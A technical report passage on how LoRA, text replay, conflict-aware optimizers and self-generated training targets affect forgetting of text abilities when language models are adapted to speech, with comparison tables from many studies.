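Raising the LoRA rank from 16 to 24 lowered accuracy on typed questions to 79.3 percent on LLaMA Questions and 54.7 percent on Web Questions. Both scores are below those for full fine-tuning, even though LoRA was still training far fewer parameters. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that LoRA is safe at every low rank.

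### LoRA compared with adding text

Tan, Inaguma and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with a remedy that changes the training data in *SSR*. Their SSR-Connector cuts a recording into chunks that each match one text token, and compresses each chunk into a single vector. In the first stage of training, they froze Llama 3 and trained the connector to produce vectors close to Llama 3's own vectors for the same words. In the second, they froze the connector and trained Llama 3 to predict the next word of a transcript from the speech before it.

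They ran the second stage in three ways: full fine-tuning, LoRA with rank 256 and $\alpha = 512$, and multitask training, which sampled speech and plain text with equal probability. LoRA at this rank isn't especially small, since it trains 2.1 million parameters for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an eighth of the full count. The table gives accuracy in percent after 5,000 updates. MMLU tests knowledge. In the story test, the model chooses the more plausible of two endings, and in the grammar test, the more grammatical of two sentences.

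| Second-stage training | MMLU, typed | Stories, typed | Stories, spoken | Grammar, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 80.9 | 62.2 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.4 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 68.8 |
| LoRA | 58.2 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| Multitask | 63.1 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 68.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's MMLU score by 7.9 points. LoRA prevented less than 1 point of that loss, while multitask training, which adds text to the training data, prevented 5.7 and also produced the best speech scores. LoRA's MMLU score kept falling as training continued, so stopping early would probably have preserved more text ability than limiting the rank did.

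It is unclear whether the backbone needed this second stage. No method raised either spoken score by more than 1.6 points. After multitask training, the model made fewer transcription errors, but its accuracy on MMLU with spoken questions and typed answer options fell from 61.7 to 48.1 percent. Tan and colleagues attribute such losses to damaged text ability.

### Updates that avoid conflict

LoRA restricts the rank of the correction without checking whether it harms text. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Control*, developed a method called SIFT that does look for such harm during training. At each step it calculates how the weights should change to improve text output and how they should change to improve speech output. For each weight matrix, it measures the cosine similarity between the two changes:

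$$\tau = \frac{\nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert\,\lVert\nabla g\rVert},$$

where $f$ is the error on text and $g$ the error on speech. A negative value means that improving one tends to worsen the other. When $\tau$ falls below a threshold, SIFT takes the main directions of both changes, adjusts them until they are all at right angles to each other, and updates the matrix along the combined set. Otherwise it uses Muon, an existing training algorithm that gives every direction in an update equal strength.

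BLUR, an earlier method, removes the part of one change that conflicts with the other. Huang's team found in a text experiment that the discarded part also contained useful information, so SIFT keeps both sets of directions. SIFT doesn't require a low rank, and in the speech experiment the team kept all the directions because using fewer had no clear benefit.

In that experiment, the team trained GLM-4-Voice, which already handled speech, on mixed speech and text versions of three question sets covering logical inference, common sense and elementary science. The table shows its average accuracy across the three, in percent. AdamW is a standard training algorithm.

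| Training method | Typed question, text answer | Typed question, spoken answer | Spoken question, text answer | Spoken question, spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 40.2 | 27.3 | 24.3 |
| AdamW | 73.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 48.1 |
| Muon | 72.4 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 49.3 |
| BLUR | 71.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 44.4 |
| SIFT | 73.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 53.3 |

SIFT clearly improved results on spoken questions. On typed questions with text answers, it did about as well as AdamW, but it scored lower on elementary science, 64.1 percent compared with 68.2. The experiment also provides little evidence about forgetting. Every method raised the typed scores because the training data came from the same question sets as the tests, and the team didn't test unrelated abilities such as following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

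On the inference questions, the conflict between text and speech was concentrated in the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens to draw on. If other speech models show the same pattern, developers using other methods could limit how much those matrices change and let the rest of the network change more freely.

### What LoRA can be relied on for

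LoRA reduces the number of trained parameters and keeps the original weights intact by storing the changes in a separate low-rank update. Switching that update off for typed prompts, as Phi-4-Multimodal is designed to do, restores the backbone's text behavior exactly.

There is no such guarantee when the correction is left on. LoRA prevented a tenth to a third of the text loss in LLaMA-Omni's larger version and SSR-Connector, and none of it in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*. SALMONN and LTU-AS, which had the worst forgetting rates in Speech-IFEval, also used LoRA. VoiceTextBlender lost text ability too when its developers trained it with LoRA and without text data.

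The training data probably explains much of this, because examples that reward only transcripts do nothing to preserve the model's other responses. A behavior such as always transcribing may also be simple enough to fit in a few directions, in which case a low rank would do little to prevent it. Choosing settings only for speech accuracy adds to the risk, because a higher learning rate or scaling factor can make the correction large enough to harm text abilities. Developers who use LoRA therefore need to test typed prompts while they choose the rank, scaling factor and length of training. Lowering the scaling factor afterward can recover some of the lost text ability, but it usually reduces speech ability.

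## Mixing text data into speech training

Training on recordings alone doesn't penalize a model for getting worse at typed prompts. Replay adds that penalty by mixing text examples, or examples from earlier training stages, into the current data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, a study of text models, write the combined objective as

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

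where $\lambda$ sets how much the old material counts. A developer can get a similar effect by choosing how often replay examples appear in the training batches.

The replayed text can be the data on which the backbone originally trained, if the developer has access to it. Otherwise the developer can substitute public text of a similar kind, or have the backbone write text itself before speech training starts. (Preference data can be replayed too, at the stage that uses it.)

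### Replay at half a percent

Hsiao and colleagues tested replay on their model built from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with the image encoder removed and 10,000 speech tokens added. They trained it in three stages: two passes through LibriSpeech's 960 hours of read English for speech recognition, two more for speech synthesis, and one pass through spoken questions and answers synthesized from Magpie-Air, a public collection of written instructions and responses.

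Let $D_i$ be the dataset for stage $i$, and $D_0$ the text data that stands for the backbone's earlier training. With replay, stage $i$ uses

$$D_i' = D_i \cup \bigcup_{j=0}^{i-1}\mathrm{Sample}\big(D_j,\ s\,|D_i|\big),$$

where $|D_i|$ is the number of examples in $D_i$ and $s$ is the sampling ratio. The team set $s$ to 0.005. If each stage had 100,000 new examples, the model would train on the following mixture.

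| Stage | New examples | Replayed text | Replayed recognition | Replayed synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 100,000 | 500 | – | – |
| Synthesis | 100,000 | 500 | 500 | – |
| Spoken questions | 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The number of replayed examples depends on the size of the current dataset, so a large earlier dataset contributes no more than a small one. Plain text never exceeds half a percent of the mixture.

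Llama's original instruction data wasn't available, so the team used written examples from Magpie-Air as $D_0$. Llama 3 8B, a different model from the same series as the backbone, generated Magpie-Air, so the replayed text is a close substitute for text generated by the backbone itself.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns show replay combined with another remedy, either averaging the weights from all stages or weakening the LoRA correction.

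| Test | Original | No remedy | Replay | Replay and averaging | Replay and weaker LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Questions, typed | 70.0 | 14.3 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA Questions, spoken, text answers | – | 7.3 | 50.3 | 44.7 | 50.7 |
| LLaMA Questions, spoken, spoken answers | – | 8.0 | 28.7 | 16.7 | 28.7 |
| Web Questions, typed | 61.5 | 3.6 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 55.3 |
| Web Questions, spoken, text answers | – | 1.5 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
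| Web Questions, spoken, spoken answers | – | 0.8 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA, typed | 78.9 | 6.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| TriviaQA, spoken, text answers | – | 3.1 | 25.2 | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| TriviaQA, spoken, spoken answers | – | 1.9 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Instruction following (IFEval), typed | 67.1 | 9.2 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 49.0 |

Without a remedy, the model lost most of its ability to answer typed questions. Replay prevented 93 percent of the loss on LLaMA Questions and 83 percent on TriviaQA, but only 66 percent on IFEval, possibly because Magpie-Air is a general collection with few of the exact constraints that IFEval checks.

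Replay also made the model much better at speech. Spoken questions require the same knowledge as typed ones, so protecting that knowledge should help with both. But the replayed speech recognition and synthesis examples may also have helped by preserving those skills during the last stage. Hsiao's team didn't test text replay alone, so the two effects can't be separated.

Spoken answers remained poor even with replay. The model writes its answer as text before saying it, yet accuracy on LLaMA Questions fell from 50.3 percent in text to 28.7 percent in speech. Much of that loss probably comes from turning the written answer into intelligible speech, which replaying text can't fix.

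Accuracy on typed questions fell most sharply during the synthesis stage, when the model first had to produce speech tokens. It then rose slightly while the model learned spoken question answering. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that the written answers in that stage's training data restored some of the model's earlier knowledge.

The size of the collapse is weak evidence about the effect of LoRA alone. The team applied LoRA at rank 64 to the attention matrices but fully trained the embedding table, the output layer and the last five attention layers. This full training may have caused much of the damage.

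The experiment is also a weak test of the alternatives to replay. In the simple weighted average, the final model's weights counted for 90 percent and the original model's for 2 percent. Without replay, this raised accuracy on typed questions from LLaMA Questions from 14.3 to 19.3 percent, while two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, lowered it to 12.7 and 4.0 percent. Weakening LoRA by reducing $\alpha$ from 16 to 15 or 14 gave accuracies of 15.0 and 16.0 percent, but this leaves at least 87 percent of LoRA's correction in place and doesn't affect the fully trained layers. Stronger versions of either method might have done better or worse.

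Adding the weighted average to replay raised typed accuracy by 1 to 3 points but cut the accuracy of spoken answers by 40 percent or more. Combining replay with a lower LoRA $\alpha$ of 14 had little effect on most scores. Hsiao and colleagues tried only one sampling ratio, so a little more text might have helped more than either addition.

### Joint training at 15 percent

VoiceTextBlender used far more text. In its single stage of training, 15 percent of the sampled examples were written conversations, about 76 percent were speech recognition and translation, and nearly 4 percent were written questions about recordings. The remaining 6 percent or so were general instructions with some or all of the sentences turned into speech.

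Peng and colleagues compared this mixture with three alternatives that used no text-only data. The first trained the same LoRA correction on speech data alone, the second kept the backbone frozen, and the third trained only the encoder and adapter for 100,000 steps, then added LoRA for another 15,000. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests complex reasoning, and MMLU tests knowledge. All figures are percentages except the spoken question answering score, which GPT-4 assigned and where higher is better.

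| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | BBH | MMLU | Spoken IFEval | Questions about recordings | English word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | – | – | – |
| Speech and text together | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 19.1 | 0.828 | 7.9 |
| Speech only | 2.4 | 12.9 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 18.1 | 0.828 | 7.8 |
| Frozen backbone | 24.8 | 20.9 | 33.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 0.028 | 10.0 |
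| Two stages, speech only | 6.8 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 13.5 | 0.666 | 8.9 |

The joint model kept nearly all of its backbone's text ability, apart from a loss of about 3 points on BBH, and performed about as well on speech as the model trained only on speech. The largest drop in speech accuracy from including text was 1 point on a standard measure of English-to-German translation, from 30.6 to 29.6.

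The speech-only model's training data still included partly spoken general instructions with written answers, but these evidently weren't enough to preserve its behavior on fully written prompts. BBH includes many multiple-choice questions, so guessing should produce a higher score than the model's near-zero result. The model probably failed to write answers in a form the scoring program could recognize, so some of the drop in its score may come from output format rather than reasoning.

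Delaying LoRA didn't prevent forgetting either. After only 15,000 steps with LoRA, the two-stage model had lost most of its mathematical ability and scored close to chance on MMLU. It also did worse at speech than the model that used LoRA from the start, though it had far fewer steps to adapt its backbone.

The backbone was weak even before speech training, which limits what we can learn from the experiment. It solved only a quarter of the mathematics problems, and its MMLU score was about 10 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A stronger model could lose more abilities, including multi-step reasoning that this backbone could barely do.

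Peng and colleagues started from the raw 2.5-billion-parameter Gemma model instead of a stronger official chat version because Google hadn't released the data it used to train the chat versions. They tuned the raw model on their own text data before adding speech, so they could then replay text from the same source. This is close to ideal for replay, but a developer starting from someone else's finished chat model usually can't reproduce it.

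### How much text is enough

Mixing in 0.5 percent text prevented most of the loss of factual knowledge in Hsiao's experiment, and mixing in 15 percent prevented nearly all measured loss in Peng's. SSR-Connector's multitask run used text half the time and still lost about 2 points on MMLU. The models, training lengths and types of speech data all differed, so these results don't give a general rule.

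Some published ratios are also shares of examples while others are shares of tokens, and the two can be very different. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a text model adapted for Welsh, British culture and computer tasks. The three replay datasets made up 22 percent of the examples but only about 10 percent of the tokens, because the computer tasks were much longer. Hsiao's half percent is a share of examples, so the share of tokens could be higher or lower.

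The largest replay effort so far went into NVIDIA's Audex, a model that understands and generates speech, music and other sounds. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*. They built Audex from Nemotron-Cascade-2, a 30-billion-parameter text model, and had access to the 303 billion tokens of text used to fine-tune it. Text made up 59 percent of the training mixture while Audex learned to generate audio, and 69 percent when the team added speech recognition, translation and audio understanding.

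Audex's final scores are close to its backbone's on most text-based tests. It scored 91.2 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 92.4 for the backbone, and 78.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 79.8. It lost more on IFBench, a hard test of instruction following, where it scored 77.8 percent, compared with the backbone's 82.9.

Replay only partly explains Audex's text performance. After training on audio and text together, Audex scored only 52.4 percent on IFBench. It then underwent text-only reinforcement learning much like its backbone's, whose first stage raised the score to 78.0 percent. Audex's instruction following was therefore largely learned after the audio training rather than preserved through it. To repeat this, other developers would need the backbone's reinforcement learning data and methods as well as its text training data.

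Studies that mix text and speech in pre-training also differ on the best ratio. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) found that in small models, 2.5 percent text greatly improved text prediction, and up to 5 percent did not harm audio performance. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) got its best balance with two text tokens for each speech token, and *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) used 60 percent text.

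### How close the text is to the original

The speech experiments above don't compare sources of text under otherwise equal conditions. The best evidence on this comes from text-only work by Marek and colleagues, who tested original, substitute and self-generated data with two kinds of replay loss. One is the usual next-token loss, which raises the probability of each next word in the replayed text. The other is the KL divergence between the original and current models' predictions, which penalizes any change from the original predictions.

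The difference matters when the text comes from elsewhere. Suppose the backbone gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 at some point in a text, and "no" 0.1. If the backbone generates the replay data, "yes" will appear there nine times in ten. A model that gives "yes" probability $p$ then has an average next-token loss of

$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.9$. Training on this text holds the model where it started. If "yes" follows only 60 percent of the time in substitute text, the lowest loss is at $p=0.6$, so replay pulls the model away from its original prediction. The KL penalty avoids this, because it takes only the context from the substitute text and still uses the backbone's 0.9 as the target.

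Marek's team found this pattern when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Meta hasn't released Llama's pre-training data, so the team substituted the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. With the next-token loss, replaying that data caused more forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge than no replay. With the KL penalty, replaying the same data almost eliminated forgetting, and so did replaying text that Llama had generated.

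It was easy to get a chat model to produce such text. Chat training teaches a model to answer prompts, but it is hard to write prompts that cover everything the model learned in pre-training. The team instead gave Llama only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced text resembling its pre-training data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the start of a Python program.

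A smaller experiment compared self-generated text directly with real data. The team trained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With the KL penalty, self-generated text prevented forgetting as well as the original web text. The next-token loss was only slightly worse. The model learned less mathematics with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, and also forgot more.

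These results make self-generated text attractive for speech models whose backbones have unreleased training data, but they don't show that it would work equally well for those models. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters, and Verilog is itself text. Speech adaptation adds new kinds of input and sometimes thousands of new output tokens, so the weights may have to change much more.

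Hsiao's success with a next-token loss on substitute text is consistent with the Verilog result. A model from the backbone's series generated the substitute text, so the text was probably much closer to what the backbone would have generated than OLMo's data was to Llama's. The damage without replay was also so great that even poorly matched text might have reduced it.

### Which abilities the text covers

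Replay text most reliably protects the abilities it exercises. Before training the large version of Jupiter-N, Drayson tried data mixtures on a 4-billion-parameter text model. The replay examples were answers the original model had written to chat and instruction-following prompts.

| Version | Instruction following (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Trained without this replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
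| Trained with it | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay restored most of the lost instruction following but none of the lost mathematics. Drayson also changed other training settings between runs, so replay may not explain the whole difference, though the pattern fits the content of the examples. The large version, which also replayed some original post-training data and reasoning traces, matched its backbone on both tests.

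Hsu and colleagues trained their speech model, C-Gate, without deliberate replay. It similarly kept its score in school mathematics, which its speech training had covered, but got worse at following instructions.

Varied replay data also helps a model retain facts. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a text-only study, compared two ways of choosing replay data that gave about the same number of tokens. The model forgot noticeably less when the data covered a wider range of facts. Ten thousand varied passages are therefore likely to be more useful than ten thousand on a few popular subjects.

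Audex may have a gap of this kind in its handling of long documents. Kong's team left out text examples longer than 200,000 tokens, and the audio data had few or no very long inputs, since most speech clips lasted from a few seconds to about twenty. In tests of finding a piece of information hidden in a long text, Audex scored 99.4 percent at 256,000 tokens, against 100 for its backbone. At a million tokens, Audex scored 83.4 percent and its backbone 99.0. Nobody has tested whether longer replay examples would have prevented the drop.

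General text can also make some behavior worse. *CapTrack* (2026), another text-only study, trained models on legal material with and without general replay data. Replay reduced forgetting for some abilities and increased it for others, particularly the models' behavioral habits and how they followed required protocols. This is likely because replayed answers teach their style as well as their content. If a substitute dataset contains long, chatty answers, a model that used to be brief may become chatty.

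Safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, also needs to be preserved. Hsiao's and Peng's tests covered knowledge, reasoning and instruction following but not refusals, so they don't show whether ordinary instruction data preserves this behavior.

### Costs and failures

Replaying text uses computation that could have gone to speech. The amount is trivial at Hsiao's ratio, but Audex's two main stages of audio training included about 600 billion tokens of replayed text, roughly two thirds of their total, and ran on a cluster of 512 GPUs. The KL penalty adds more computation because the frozen original model must also run on the replayed text. Marek and colleagues limited this by making the replay batches a quarter of the size of the others.

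If the total number of examples is fixed, replay also leaves fewer examples for the new task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* tested this trade-off with text models that proposed abilities worth preserving and wrote practice questions for them. With 59 replay examples, this method reduced forgetting on held-out tasks to 3.5 percent of previously correct answers, compared with 5.0 percent for random replay. But accuracy on the new task rose by only 0.49 points instead of 0.98. Both differences are small, and Peng's results suggest that the trade-off can nearly disappear with enough training on speech.

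Replay can't give a model more capacity when it has none to spare. Marek's team trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then trained it further on Spanish. Even with the KL penalty, the model improved in Spanish only by getting worse at English. A version trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish and kept its English. Developers often train small commercial models on a great deal of text to make them cheap to run, and it may be harder to teach these models speech without weakening their text abilities. The experiment used much smaller models than any speech system in this report, so it doesn't show how much text training would cause this problem in those systems.

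A low learning rate reduces forgetting but requires more training steps. In Marek's text experiments, replay made it possible to train quickly with little forgetting. Chen, Ku and colleagues (2026) faced the same trade-off with a speech model in *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion*. Their model, Diffuplex, starts from a text model that drafts and refines a whole block of words in parallel. With a low learning rate, its answers were coherent but didn't reflect enough of what the user had said. With a higher one, it used the speech better but began to repeat itself and stop in the wrong places. Neither text-only replay nor separate learning rates for the encoder, adapter and language model solved the problem.

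The team doesn't report how much text they replayed or where it came from, so a better mixture might have worked. But the failure is understandable, because text replay trains a model to answer typed prompts well, and Diffuplex's problem was with spoken ones. The team therefore kept a frozen copy of the text model, gave it the written version of each spoken request, and trained Diffuplex to match its predictions.

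## Training on answers the text model itself would give

Most speech training sets pair a recording with an answer written by a person or by some other model. A developer can instead get the answers from the text model being trained. That model can't process audio yet, so it reads a text description of the recording along with an instruction and writes a response. Training then replaces the description with the recording and raises the probability of the same response.

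In *AudioChatLlama*, Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this with transcripts as the only description of the audio. They gave Llama-2-chat the transcripts of about 45,000 hours of English audiobooks, as if a user had typed them, and stored its replies. They then trained an audio encoder to produce vectors that made the frozen Llama model give the same replies. Book fragments are strange prompts, and Llama treated one that ended in a signature as a request to commit forgery and apologized that it couldn't help. Even that reply is a usable target, because the encoder only has to have the same effect on Llama as the written words.

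Replay also sometimes uses text that the backbone wrote, as in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, but it pairs that text with text prompts. The prompts for the method in this section contain speech, so the loss doesn't directly measure how well the model answers typed prompts.

The method is closer to distillation. Let $d$ be the description, $a$ the audio and $q$ the instruction. If the backbone $Q_\phi$ samples its answer $y$ from its own probabilities, the average loss of the speech model $P_\theta$ is

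$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[-\ln P_\theta(y\mid a,q)\big] = H\big(Q_\phi(\cdot\mid d,q)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_\phi(\cdot\mid d,q)\parallel P_\theta(\cdot\mid a,q)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ is fixed, so training reduces the same kind of divergence as SALAD's distillation objective. But distillation compares whole distributions at every position, while a stored answer has only one word at each position. Across many sampled answers, the words still reflect how confident the backbone was. Developers who sample at a low temperature, such as 0.05, lose this information about confidence, because the backbone then almost always gives its most likely answer.

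### Why a one-word label changes how a model answers

Both items below use the same three-second clip of a woman speaking slowly and very quietly. The first comes from *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and the second is a typical item from an emotion recognition dataset.

| | Answer from the backbone | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | "If not me, then who?" | "If not me, then who?" |
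| Instruction | Describe the core of the clip with brevity. | What is the speaker's emotion? |
| Target | A melancholic, introspective tone, questioning one's identity and purpose. | Sad |

Lu's team got the first target by giving Llama 3.1 the clip's transcript and a list of labels, including "Emotion: Sad" and "Volume: Very low". Once the speech model's vectors convey the sadness as clearly as the written label did, the target is already a likely answer, so the model has little left to learn from it.

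The human label, "Sad", is also correct, but a chat model wouldn't normally answer with only the label. Suppose the backbone, after reading the description, would start its answer with "The" 90 percent of the time and with "Sad" 2 percent of the time. The loss on "Sad" is then $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$, even if the model has identified the emotion correctly. Training can reduce that loss only by making bare labels more likely. Thousands of such examples teach the model to answer in one word, even when a user wants an explanation.

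Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *BLSP-Emo*. They started from a speech model that already understood words and trained copies of it on the same emotional recordings with different targets. One copy was trained to produce the human emotion label. The others were trained to produce a continuation of the sentence in the right emotional tone, written either by ChatGPT or by the model's own backbone, Qwen-7B-Chat. GPT-4 then scored the copies' responses to spoken instructions from 0 to 10.

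| Target | Emotions recognized (%) | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.8 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Human label | 80.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT's continuation | 68.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Backbone's continuation | 83.8 | 8.8 | 7.7 |

Training on the labels taught the model to recognize emotions but nearly destroyed its ability to respond to spoken instructions. ChatGPT's continuations were fluent and full-length, but training on them still lowered quality by 2.5 points, so target length isn't the only factor that affects quality. Mixing the labels with ordinary continuations from the backbone kept quality at 8.3, so developers with labeled data can still use it.

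### DeSTA2 and DeSTA2.5-Audio

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeSTA2*, extended the descriptions beyond transcripts. They collected 155 hours of speech and described each clip by its words and up to eleven other attributes, such as accent, pitch and background noise. Some attributes came from existing annotations and others from specialized recognition models. They gave Llama 3 8B each description with the same prompt, "What can you hear from the audio?", and used its answer as the training target. They trained only a 22-million-parameter adapter between Whisper and the frozen Llama model. DeSTA2 also receives Whisper's transcript as text, alongside the adapter's vectors.

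The team built other training sets from the same metadata and compared the resulting models on 48 speech classification tasks. DeSTA2 averaged 56.8 percent. Training on question-and-answer pairs from the much larger Llama 3 70B gave 50.6 percent at best, and using the descriptions themselves as targets gave 33.1 percent. The worst result, 7.2 percent, came from training on captions that Llama 3 8B wrote under a system prompt with captioning instructions. The speech model trained on these captions tended to ignore its instructions and produce captions. Targets therefore need to match what the backbone would write when given the same instructions as the speech model, which isn't guaranteed by having the backbone write them.

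These failures also show why freezing the backbone isn't enough. An adapter can learn to produce vectors that work like a hidden instruction to write a caption, and the frozen model will then write one.

DeSTA2.5-Audio uses the same design with about 7,000 prompts and 7,000 hours of speech, music and other sounds, which make 5 million training items. Its adapter has 131 million parameters. On Speech-IFEval it scored 93.9 percent, against 93.5 for its backbone, Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, trained on 510,000 hours, was better at identifying sounds and voices, scoring 81.2 percent to DeSTA2.5-Audio's 76.7. When the question also required knowledge, such as whether the animal in the recording is a mammal, Qwen2-Audio-Instruct fell to 49.1 percent and DeSTA2.5-Audio only to 69.9.

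To test how much the source of the answers matters, Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500,000 items, keeping the recordings, descriptions and prompts the same and changing only the model that wrote the answers. Perplexity measures how unexpected those answers are to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Backbone weights | Author of the targets | Perplexity | Speech tasks (%) | Questions requiring knowledge (%) | Forgetting rate (%) |
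|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Llama 3.1 8B itself | 1.61 | 66.1 | 61.3 | −2.2 |
| Frozen | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.20 | 69.4 | 67.4 | −4.1 |
| Frozen | Gemma 3 12B | 4.85 | 58.2 | 32.3 | −2.8 |
| Frozen | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B itself | 1.61 | 66.5 | 64.9 | −2.5 |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | 3.54 | 69.4 | 52.9 | −10.1 |

The fourth row is empty because that model collapsed into repetition and nonsense after the fourth pass through the data. Gemma's targets had even higher perplexity but caused no collapse, so perplexity alone doesn't predict collapse.

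In the table from Lu's team, answers from Llama 3.1 70B gave better results on the speech tasks and the knowledge questions than the model's own answers did, though slightly worse instruction following. This doesn't fully support the team's conclusion that a model's own answers consistently beat those of other models, including larger ones. A stronger model from the same family may write better answers in a style close enough to do little harm.

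With the backbone frozen, the choice of which model wrote the training answers had little effect on instruction following, apart from the collapse. The choice mattered far more with LoRA, where training on Qwen's answers quadrupled the loss in instruction following. The model trained this way did well on the speech tasks, so the LoRA update seems to have learned Qwen's style along with the task. When the backbone wrote its own training answers, adding LoRA barely reduced instruction following but also brought little benefit.

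### Rephrasing for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning reveals that its input was text. When Grinberg and Shahmohammadi (2026), in *ALARM*, asked Qwen3-4B-Thinking about a speaker's tone, its reasoning referred to "the metadata provided". A speech model trained on such text would learn to mention metadata when it has only a recording. Telling Qwen3-4B-Thinking not to mention the metadata didn't work, because it then discussed that rule in its reasoning.

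Their solution is to have the model reason and answer as usual, then rewrite both the reasoning and the answer as if it had heard the audio. The reference to metadata becomes "From the audio I perceive". The training target excludes the reasoning the model generates while rewriting.

Grinberg and Shahmohammadi say that having the backbone rewrite the answers avoids any mismatch with its own style. This is only partly true, because the model is following rewriting rules when it produces the text, and the DeSTA2 captions show that extra rules can matter a great deal. The team doesn't report a comparison between rewritten and original answers, so the benefit of this step is plausible but unmeasured.

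ALARM was trained on 6 million items with its backbone frozen. Its best version uses no transcript and combines features from four audio encoders. This version scored 78.3 percent on the reasoning questions of MMSU, a test of spoken language understanding. Qwen2.5-Omni, which has nearly twice as many parameters and was trained on about 200 times as many audio tokens, scored 79.8 percent.

The team also concludes that fine-tuning the backbone improves audio ability and damages text ability, but its evidence comes from other developers' models. It reports no experiment fine-tuning ALARM's own backbone. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 47.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 56.3 for the text model Qwen2.5. Megrez-3B-Omni lost only 0.9 points on the same test, but 6 on programming. The damage evidently depends on how developers fine-tune the backbone.

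### Do these targets prevent forgetting?

BLSP-Emo and DiVA also learned from their own backbones, but their forgetting rates on Speech-IFEval are about −18 percent, compared with −3.6 percent for DeSTA2. These losses must come from trouble with written instructions that accompany a recording, not from forgetting in the strict sense, because both models still process typed prompts with the original weights. DiVA's backbone was frozen, and BLSP-Emo's LoRA correction acts only at positions that hold speech.

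One likely reason is the role speech played in training. DiVA learned from transcripts with no written instruction, and Held and colleagues matched only the backbone's internal state for the first token of its reply. They also added a loss that pulled the audio vectors toward the vectors of the transcript's words. Without that loss, DiVA replied to what the speaker said and ignored written instructions. When asked to translate a recording, this version answered in the right language 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the full version.

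In training, BLSP-Emo was always prompted to continue the spoken sentence. When Lu and colleagues asked it for a transcript in Speech-IFEval, it got 56 percent of the words wrong. Adding an unrelated formatting request to the prompt cut that to 26 percent. The recordings were the same, so much of the error came from how the model interpreted the request.

A lack of variety in the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because DeSTA2 also used just one prompt in training. In the DeSTA2.5-Audio comparison, using a single prompt changed the forgetting rate only from −2.2 to −3.7 percent. The task may matter more. DeSTA2's prompt has the model describe the recording, whereas DiVA trains the model to answer it as a message.

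Another important difference is whether the backbone receives a transcript. DeSTA2 receives the spoken words as text, and so does DeSTA2.5-Audio whenever it detects speech, as *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) also notes. Their backbones therefore receive much of the same input as the text-only reference system in Speech-IFEval. BLSP-Emo and DiVA must get all their information about the speech from audio vectors. Every model in the DeSTA2.5-Audio comparison had the transcript, so we can't tell from that experiment how much of the good score is due to the transcript.

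Neither a transcript nor written instructions seem to be essential. In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to captions of speech, music and other sounds without any instruction, then trained only a two-layer projector to reproduce those responses from the audio. The resulting model leads open audio models on the instruction-following part of the MMAU-Pro benchmark, but this ranking doesn't measure how far it falls below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself.

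Even if a recording and its caption produce the same responses without an instruction, they may not do so under every instruction, contrary to what Zhou's team argues. Llama's answer about the sad clip doesn't mention that the speaker is a woman. An adapter could reproduce that answer perfectly without passing on her gender, and the model would then fail when a user asked about it. Longer responses to more varied recordings make such gaps rarer, and the team says that results depend on this coverage.

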